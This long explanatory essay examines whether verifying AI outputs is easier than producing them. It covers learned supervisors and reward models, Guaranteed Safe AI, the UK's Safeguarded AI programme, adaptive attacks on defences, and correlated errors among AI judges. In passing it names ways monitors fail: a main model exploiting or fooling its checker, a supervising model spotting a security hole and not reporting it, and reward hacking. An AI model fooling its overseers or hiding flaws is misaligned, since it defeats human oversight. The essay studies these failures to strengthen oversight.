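John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, argues that the intuition that checking is easier than solving comes from a biased selection of problems. NP is, roughly, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. Most computer scientists believe, though nobody has proved it, that some of these problems are much harder to solve than to check. But these problems were chosen for being easy to check, so they don't show that checking is easier in general. Wentworth's counterexample is the task of writing a program that eventually halts. Writing one is trivial, but no algorithm can decide for every possible program whether it halts.

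Cook's example of multiplying primes shows how both can be right. Suppose someone multiplies two large primes and hands over only the product, claiming that it has exactly two prime factors. The number was easy to produce, but there is no known practical way to check the claim. If the producer also hands over the primes, checking it is easy. Similarly, a customer can demand a proof that a program halts and reject any program that comes without one. This rejects some good programs, but the only consequence is that the producer has to try again.

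The evidence a producer can supply depends on the claim. One example is enough to show that a program has a security hole. The alignment researcher Jan Leike bases a plan for supervision on this in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. People are bad at finding bugs in a large body of code, but they can much more easily judge whether a possible bug is real when a second model points it out.

A program has no security hole only if it is safe on every possible input, so no single example can show that it has none. If the second model reports nothing, it may have missed a hole, or found one and not reported it. Visitors to Wei's website can likewise see that the pages load but not that the site is secure. A formal proof could show that a program is secure, but only in the sense that the formal statement defines, and even a true statement may have no proof short enough to find.

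Wentworth thinks much depends on this disagreement. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, he contrasts his view with the one he attributes to Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, that checking is generally easy. If Christiano is right, Wentworth writes, people can delegate work to AI in a deep and general way. But many safety claims are claims that nothing harmful is hidden anywhere, and Wei's examples offer little reassurance about those.

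### When one learned system supervises another

Many safety plans use a second neural network as the checker. Adam Gleave, one of the researchers behind the attack on KataGo, argued in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) that these plans fail if the main system can exploit the helper systems that train or check it. He expected that it usually could, because he knew of no learned system for a non-trivial task that had withstood a well-resourced attack.

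He considers the risk highest when the helper's score is the training signal, as with reward models, because training then rewards any output that fools the helper, whether or not the main system intends to. Learning from human examples is safer because the model is trained to match the examples and isn't rewarded for fooling a scorer, but it also limits the model to roughly human ability.

Gleave rates the risk as low to medium when developers use the helper only to audit a finished model. But he points out that a lab is unlikely to abandon an expensive model after one failed check. The lab will probably adjust the training and try again, which gives an unsafe version more chances to pass, as in resampling.

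Gleave also gives reasons to doubt his own conclusion. More capable systems are often more robust, so current ones may be vulnerable partly because they are less capable. The prompt-injection results for newer language models give this some support. Defenders can also win eventually. Codebreakers broke one cipher after another for decades, but the Advanced Encryption Standard, adopted in 2001, was still considered secure when he wrote. And an overseer that keeps learning can correct itself after an exploit, if people notice the exploit in time.

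In 2023, Gleave put the chance of solving the problem before AI transforms society at 20%, of solving it afterwards at 45%, and of never solving it at 35%. He was most hopeful about safety methods that still work when their individual parts can be exploited.

Guaranteed Safe AI avoids part of the problem, because a proof checker isn't a learned judge. But one kind of specification that Dalrymple and colleagues describe uses neural networks to recognise human concepts in the physical world. If a network decides what counts as harm, an AI could satisfy the specification by finding harmful outcomes that the network misjudges. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a stand-in for harm may work in normal situations but fail once an AI optimises for it.

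### The dispute over physical guarantees

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, turned down an offer to co-author the Guaranteed Safe AI paper. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he objects that networks with billions of parameters are far too large for verification tools. That objection doesn't apply to versions of the proposal that verify only a network's outputs. His objection to the world model is more serious: "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit." Somebody still has to show that the world model matches reality.

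Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that a model's actions can't be checked accurately enough for strong guarantees, because physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. Even with one, he argues, it would be very hard to measure the starting conditions well enough. Martinez Suñe replied that the approach promises a quantified limit on the failure rate, not zero failures.

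Nora Ammann, a co-author of the paper, answers in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a world model must be true but need not be exact. For example, the claim that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be true without predicting the exact temperature. As with the shield, it is hard to make the model broad enough to be true but narrow enough to support useful proofs. In the comments, Hatfield-Dodds calls the claim that this is feasible "risible".

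Human behaviour is probably the hardest case. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest specifying a set of possible behaviours for each person and requiring the proof to hold for all of them. This could work for a pedestrian who may walk in any direction at a limited speed. For a chatbot, the set would have to include misunderstanding and misusing its advice, so very little advice would pass.

Machine learning could supply models that people can't write by hand. But Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that learned models are often confidently wrong in new situations, which would put a blind spot in the check. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that an agent build a symbolic version of its learned model for a verifier to analyse. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists world models with formal guarantees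 as a priority but notes they are still hard to build.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be dangerous, then accurate world models are possible. That may be so, but such a model might exist only inside the AI's network, where nobody can inspect it. They argue more convincingly that every safety method rests on assumptions about the world, and that writing them down at least lets regulators and outsiders challenge them.

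DNA synthesis shows how much depends on the choice of specification. Hatfield-Dodds criticised a proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, which he took to require a proof that each sequence is safe for humans. He said this would need about a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro replied that they meant a list of permitted sequences, drawn up by a group such as a biosafety board. A machine can easily check a sequence against a list, but the board has to do the difficult biology, and every new sequence is blocked until the board approves it. The reply also doesn't cover an example in the 2024 paper Omohundro co-wrote, in which an AI verifies that each sequence's risk of harm is below a set limit.

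Hatfield-Dodds also offered to bet that by the end of 2026 nobody would produce a mechanical lock with a formal proof that it can't be picked. One of the paper's co-authors agreed to most of the terms but later put the chance of meeting the deadline below 10%, because no relevant project had started.

### The UK's change of plan

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has committed £59 million to a programme based on these ideas, according to its *Safeguarded AI* page. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that AI could work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs.

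In late 2025, ARIA cancelled the part of the programme meant to develop specialised AI for this purpose. Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explains in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (ARIA, 2025) that general-purpose models had improved faster than expected and would probably soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA redirected the £18 million set aside for that part to tools for modelling and proof. ARIA later dropped a planned second round of projects in which AI would control physical systems, and made cybersecurity the priority.

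Ammann has since taken over as director. Her updated programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. ARIA's change of course leaves the original claim about physical systems largely untested, although a failed demonstration was not the reason for the change.

Software is a more promising place to start, because its behaviour is easier to specify than a road's. Ammann cites HACMS, an American military research programme in which verified components on real systems, including a manned helicopter, withstood sustained attacks by testers. Dalrymple suggested a verified firewall for infrastructure such as power grids. He also argued that a proof checker is much harder to reward hack than a set of tests. That is still true despite the flaws found in Lean's kernel the following summer.

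Ammann expects that as AI produces more of the proofs, trust will depend more on the specifications and assumptions, so the programme also develops tools to help people audit them. A funding call that closed in July 2026 sought teams to build verified systems and others to attack them. The programme runs until the end of 2027.

Verified software can protect infrastructure from AI-assisted attacks, but that is a different aim from checking everything an AI does. Hatfield-Dodds welcomed better software security but said it isn't really an AI safety agenda. Other commenters replied that it contributes to AI safety, for example by making it harder to steal a powerful model.

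## How can one tell whether a blind spot is gone or only harder to find?

After repairing or wrapping a system, one can run five tests to find out what happened to a blind spot. A failure on any test is informative, but a pass supports only a limited conclusion.

| Test | If failures appear | If none appear |
|---|---|---|
| Replay the old attack | The repair doesn't work | The repair blocks that attack |
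| Build a new attack on the whole defended system | The blind spot is still there or has moved, and the new attack's cost shows how much harder it is to exploit | It is gone, or too hard for this attacker to exploit |
| Score outputs with a check the system never optimised against | The usual checks were hiding failures | There are few failures of the kinds the new check covers |
| Vary the amount of search | A steady fall means search reduces the problem, and a levelling off means more search won't solve it | Search prevents the failure on the tested inputs at that budget |
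| Inspect the parts the wrapper trusts | The failure has moved, or was always possible there | Nobody has found a way around the wrapper |

### Replaying old attacks and building new ones

Replaying a known attack takes little work and quickly exposes a failed repair, but the attack's failure is much weaker evidence that the repair worked. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) treats resistance to attacks that ignore the defence as necessary but not sufficient for robustness. KataGo, for example, learned to beat the old adversary, but after Wang and colleagues fine-tuned that adversary, KataGo lost almost half its games to it.

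A defended system can also look safe because the attack has stopped working properly. Attackers usually fool an image classifier by altering an image step by step, using the network's gradient, which measures how a small change to each pixel would change the output. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference. Seven of them left attackers with a missing, random or otherwise useless gradient, but images that fooled the network still existed.

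Some of these defences cleaned up each image before classifying it, and the cleaning step had no usable gradient. Since the cleaned image is almost the same as the original, Athalye and colleagues ran the step as usual but calculated the gradient as if the image had not changed. Against defences that altered images at random, they averaged the gradient over many random alterations. Their attacks defeated six of the seven defences completely and the other partly. Four of the seven, taken alone, had an accuracy of 0% under attack. The defences had hidden the blind spot from the standard attack without removing it.

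Several signs suggest that an attack is failing because the blind spot is hidden rather than gone. An attacker with full access to the network may do worse than one without it, or random changes to the image may fool the network where optimised ones fail. The attack's success rate may also fail to rise as larger changes are allowed, or stay below 100% when there is no limit. But a defence can show none of these signs and still be vulnerable. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) describes one such defence, which relies on random noise.

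No standard attack works against every defence. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) covers 13 defences. For each one, the researchers read the paper and the source code, looked for reasons the defence might still fail, and designed an attack around them. According to *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), many academic tests of language model defences use attacks that don't adapt to the defence.

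Carlini and colleagues suggest ways to check that a new attack is a serious attempt. The attack should work on the undefended system and on a system with a planted fault. If running it for twice as long makes it more successful, the attacker stopped too early. They also count an input as vulnerable if any of the attacks succeeds on it. If two attacks each succeed on 40% of inputs, with no overlap, together they succeed on 80%.

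The attack has to target the whole system, including the wrapper, because an attack on the repaired part alone can't detect a blind spot that has moved to another part.

### Checks the system never optimised against

Developers can also find failures without an attacker by scoring ordinary outputs with a check that was not used in training, search or selection. The held-out tests that Zhao and colleagues wrote for SpecBench are an example.

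A check for blind spots becomes less useful each time developers act on its results. If they revise a system whenever it fails and keep the first version that passes, they are selecting partly for faults that the check misses. If each faulty version independently has a 5% chance of passing, there is about a 51% chance that at least one of 14 will pass. The final check therefore needs cases that developers haven't used to choose between versions.

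When nobody knows the right answers, testers can still check a model's answers for contradictions. Fluri and colleagues did this with both chess programs and language models. The 100-metre world record can only get faster, so a forecast for a later year should never be slower than one for an earlier year. GPT-4's forecasts of sporting records sometimes broke this rule. GPT-3.5-turbo was sometimes more likely to grant a suspect bail if the suspect had committed more crimes. Both models are old, but the method needs no answer key, so testers can also use it on models that answer questions better than the testers can.

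### Varying the search budget

Testing at a single search budget can't show whether more search would solve the problem. A little search completely stopped the passing exploit against KataGo. In chess, more search steadily reduced inconsistencies but did not eliminate them. The gains from resampling with an imperfect verifier level off.

Distinguishing a steady decline in failures from a levelling off requires testing a wide range of search budgets. Suppose 10% of tests fail at the smallest budget and 5% at four times that budget. If failures keep halving with every fourfold increase, 2.5% remain at 16 times the smallest budget and about 1.3% at 64 times. Suppose instead that two of the original ten percentage points are failures that more search never fixes, while the other eight shrink quickly. The failure rates could then be 5% at four times the smallest budget, 3.1% at 16 times and 2.4%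 at 64 times. With 1,000 tests per budget, the difference between 25 and 31 failures at 16 times the smallest budget could easily be chance, but the difference between about 13 and 24 at 64 times probably isn't.

The attacker should also adapt to each budget. Otherwise the failure rate may fall partly because the attack wasn't adapted to the larger budget, as with the adversary that didn't account for KataGo's search.

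### Inspecting what the wrapper trusts

Tests may never trigger a fault in a part that rarely affects the result, so someone has to work out what would happen if each part of the trusted base were wrong. For a theorem prover, the trusted base includes the formal statement, the kernel and the reporting script. For the car with a shield, it includes the assumed strength of the brakes and the network that detects the lorry.

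A fault may also exist in more than one place. After a false proof got past the kernel, Lean's developers corrected the code that decides whether an expression is a proposition. Version 4.33.1 fixed a copy of the same faulty code that remained in another file (Lean, 2026). In that release, the kernel also began checking the rules it generates for reasoning about each inductive type before relying on them.

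### Why a clean record proves little

If a system fails on a fraction p of inputs, the chance that it passes n random tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the 95% upper confidence limit on p, which is about 3/n for large n because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. So after 1,000 random tests with no failures, the system could still fail on 0.3% of inputs.

Drug regulators use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* adds that readers should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects. This also applies to AI systems, which can pass a weak set of tests because the tests miss their failures.

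A system that handles 10,000 requests a day with a 0.3% failure rate would fail 30 times a day, and more often if a search favours outputs that its scorer wrongly rates highly.

This kind of testing can't confirm very low failure rates. Carlini and colleagues point out that a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing a failure that occurs once in a billion trials. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that statistical testing can't establish the reliability that life-critical software needs. To show with 95% confidence that a program fails less than once in a billion hours, testers would need to run it for three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine.

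The 3/n bound also assumes that future inputs resemble the random test inputs. An attacker can choose an input that fails and send it every time. Even a simple adversarial search found up to nine times as many chess inconsistencies as random sampling did. A serious attack that fails is therefore better evidence than a long record without failures, because chance is unlikely to cause a failure that someone trying hard could not.

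A proof can cover inputs that nobody has tried, but it may cover fewer than people assume. Carlini and colleagues note that proofs about image classifiers usually apply only to small changes to a particular set of images.

### What a second checker adds

Adding another checker seems an obvious way to catch what the first one misses. Take a model that is right 2% of the time and a verifier that accepts every right answer and 5% of wrong ones. As calculated earlier, only 29% of the accepted answers are right. Now add a second verifier with the same error rate, and accept an answer only if both do. If their errors are independent, both accept 0.25% of wrong answers, and the share of accepted answers that are right becomes

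0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0025) = 89%

If the second verifier accepts half of the first one's false positives, the share is only 45%.

| Share of the first verifier's false positives that the second also accepts | Accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|
| 5% (independent errors) | 89% |
| 25% | 62% |
| 50% | 45% |
| 100% | 29% |

In every row, the second verifier accepts 5% of all wrong answers, so testing it alone would not tell the rows apart. Developers have to test it on the wrong answers that the first verifier accepts, which takes many labelled examples. Out of 1,000 wrong answers, the first verifier accepts about 50. If the second accepts 25 of those, the true share of the first verifier's mistakes that it also accepts could be from about 36% to 64%.

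Adding verifiers helps only slowly if they share errors. If each added verifier accepts half of the false positives that all the earlier ones accepted, it takes five added verifiers to do better than a single independent one.

### Programs and models that fail together

Engineers faced this question long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system takes a majority vote of the outputs. The reliability calculations assumed that the programs would fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested this assumption with 27 programs written by students at two universities. Each program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson accepted each program only after it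 passed 200 random tests, then ran all 27 on a million more.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents and the same specification. The agents used 23 models and three programming languages.

| | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs accepted | 27 | 48 |
| Programs with no failures in a million tests | 6 | 27 |
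| Tests on which at least two programs failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number expected if failures were independent | about 126 | about 115 |

In Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment, up to eight programs failed on the same test, and about half of the faults involved two or more programs. One task was to determine whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle at one of them. If they do, the angle can be 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, and they didn't think unclear specifications had caused the shared faults.

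Many of the agents also made the same mistake when checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. They calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is huge if the points are nearly in line, even though a much smaller circle can contain them. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs written by agents from several companies. Some of the other shared failures came from an ambiguity in the specification, which a different programmer wouldn't have fixed.

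Voting still helped. When Ron and colleagues combined the agents' programs in every possible group of three, the average number of failures per million tests fell from 387 to 131. The worst group failed 419 times, compared with 10,469 for the worst single program. But about 32% of groups still failed at least once. The average implies that nearly all of these groups failed about 419 times, presumably because at least two of their three programs shared a mistake.

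Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found that a majority vote among five programs raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91 on 224 contest-style problems. This was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all the programs came from one model, that share was below 30%. Using different models helped much more than changing the programming language or the prompt.

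Language models also share errors when they answer questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random guessing among the three wrong options would give 33%, but that baseline is low because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had made them. A model acting as judge therefore marked wrong answers as right whenever it would have made the same mistake, which led it to overrate models less accurate than itself.

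Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimated how much independent evidence a panel of judges provides. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, they carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Five small open models, each prompted in two different ways, made up a panel of ten judges. Their errors had a correlation of 0.21, so the panel was worth about 3.5 independent judges. As n grows, the formula approaches 1/ρ, so even an unlimited number of such judges would be worth fewer than five.

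Hossain and colleagues found that better judges shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91% to 93% of 400 comparisons, but their error correlation was 0.56, and they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. With the same correlation between false positives, the second verifier in the two-verifier example would accept 58% of the first one's false positives, so only 41% of accepted answers would be right. The comparison is rough because the judges were choosing the better of two responses, not accepting or rejecting answers.

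Adding weaker judges made the panel more independent but not always more accurate. A mixed panel of 11 frontier and open models was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, compared with 1.4 for the three frontier models alone. But on the first set of comparisons, the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier models. The mixed panel did better on a second set, which was about safety.

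None of these figures cover inputs designed to defeat the checkers. An attacker may be able to combine two checkers' separate faults even if the checkers never fail together on other inputs. Lean's developers learned this from a false proof that exploited unrelated bugs in two proof checkers.

### Design choices and their costs

The evidence favours combining different kinds of checker over adding more of the same kind. For a program, this could mean running tests, proving its most important property and having a person review the specification. Each check takes work to build and maintain, and each may reject correct answers. If two checkers each independently reject 10% of correct answers, the system loses 19% of them.

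A different design doesn't guarantee different errors either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with another type of automated judge. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one judge of that other type. The cause isn't clear, and some of the apparent errors may come from disagreements among the human raters or from unwritten conventions.

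When the verifier is imperfect and wrong answers do harm, drawing few samples is better. Stroebl and colleagues found that the best number of samples was often below ten. However, the system solves fewer problems when it draws fewer samples.

A system can also decline to act when its checkers disagree. Knight and Leveson give two examples from the 1980s. On the Airbus A310, two separate programs controlled the wing flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed too much. On the railways around Gothenburg, signals turned red if two programs disagreed. Both had a safe fallback, since the aircraft could land using backup procedures and a train can wait at a red signal. Without a fallback, declining may be as harmful as a wrong answer. Carlini and colleagues recommend measuring how many normal inputs a system rejects at each threshold. An attacker may also be able to cause disagreements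 to stop the service. If the checkers all make the same error, they agree and the system acts on it.

Strengthening the underlying model first can help nearly as much as adding an independent second verifier. In the example with one verifier, raising the model's accuracy from 2% to 20% raises the share of accepted answers that are right from 29% to 83%. But training a better model usually costs far more than adding a check, and the real gain may be smaller because a stronger model's mistakes are often harder to detect. If the verifier accepted 10% of the new model's wrong answers instead of 5%, 71% of accepted answers would be right. Iyengar therefore advises remeasuring a verifier's error rates whenever the model producing the answers changes. This is especially important when the verifier is itself a language model, since Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models share more of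 their errors.
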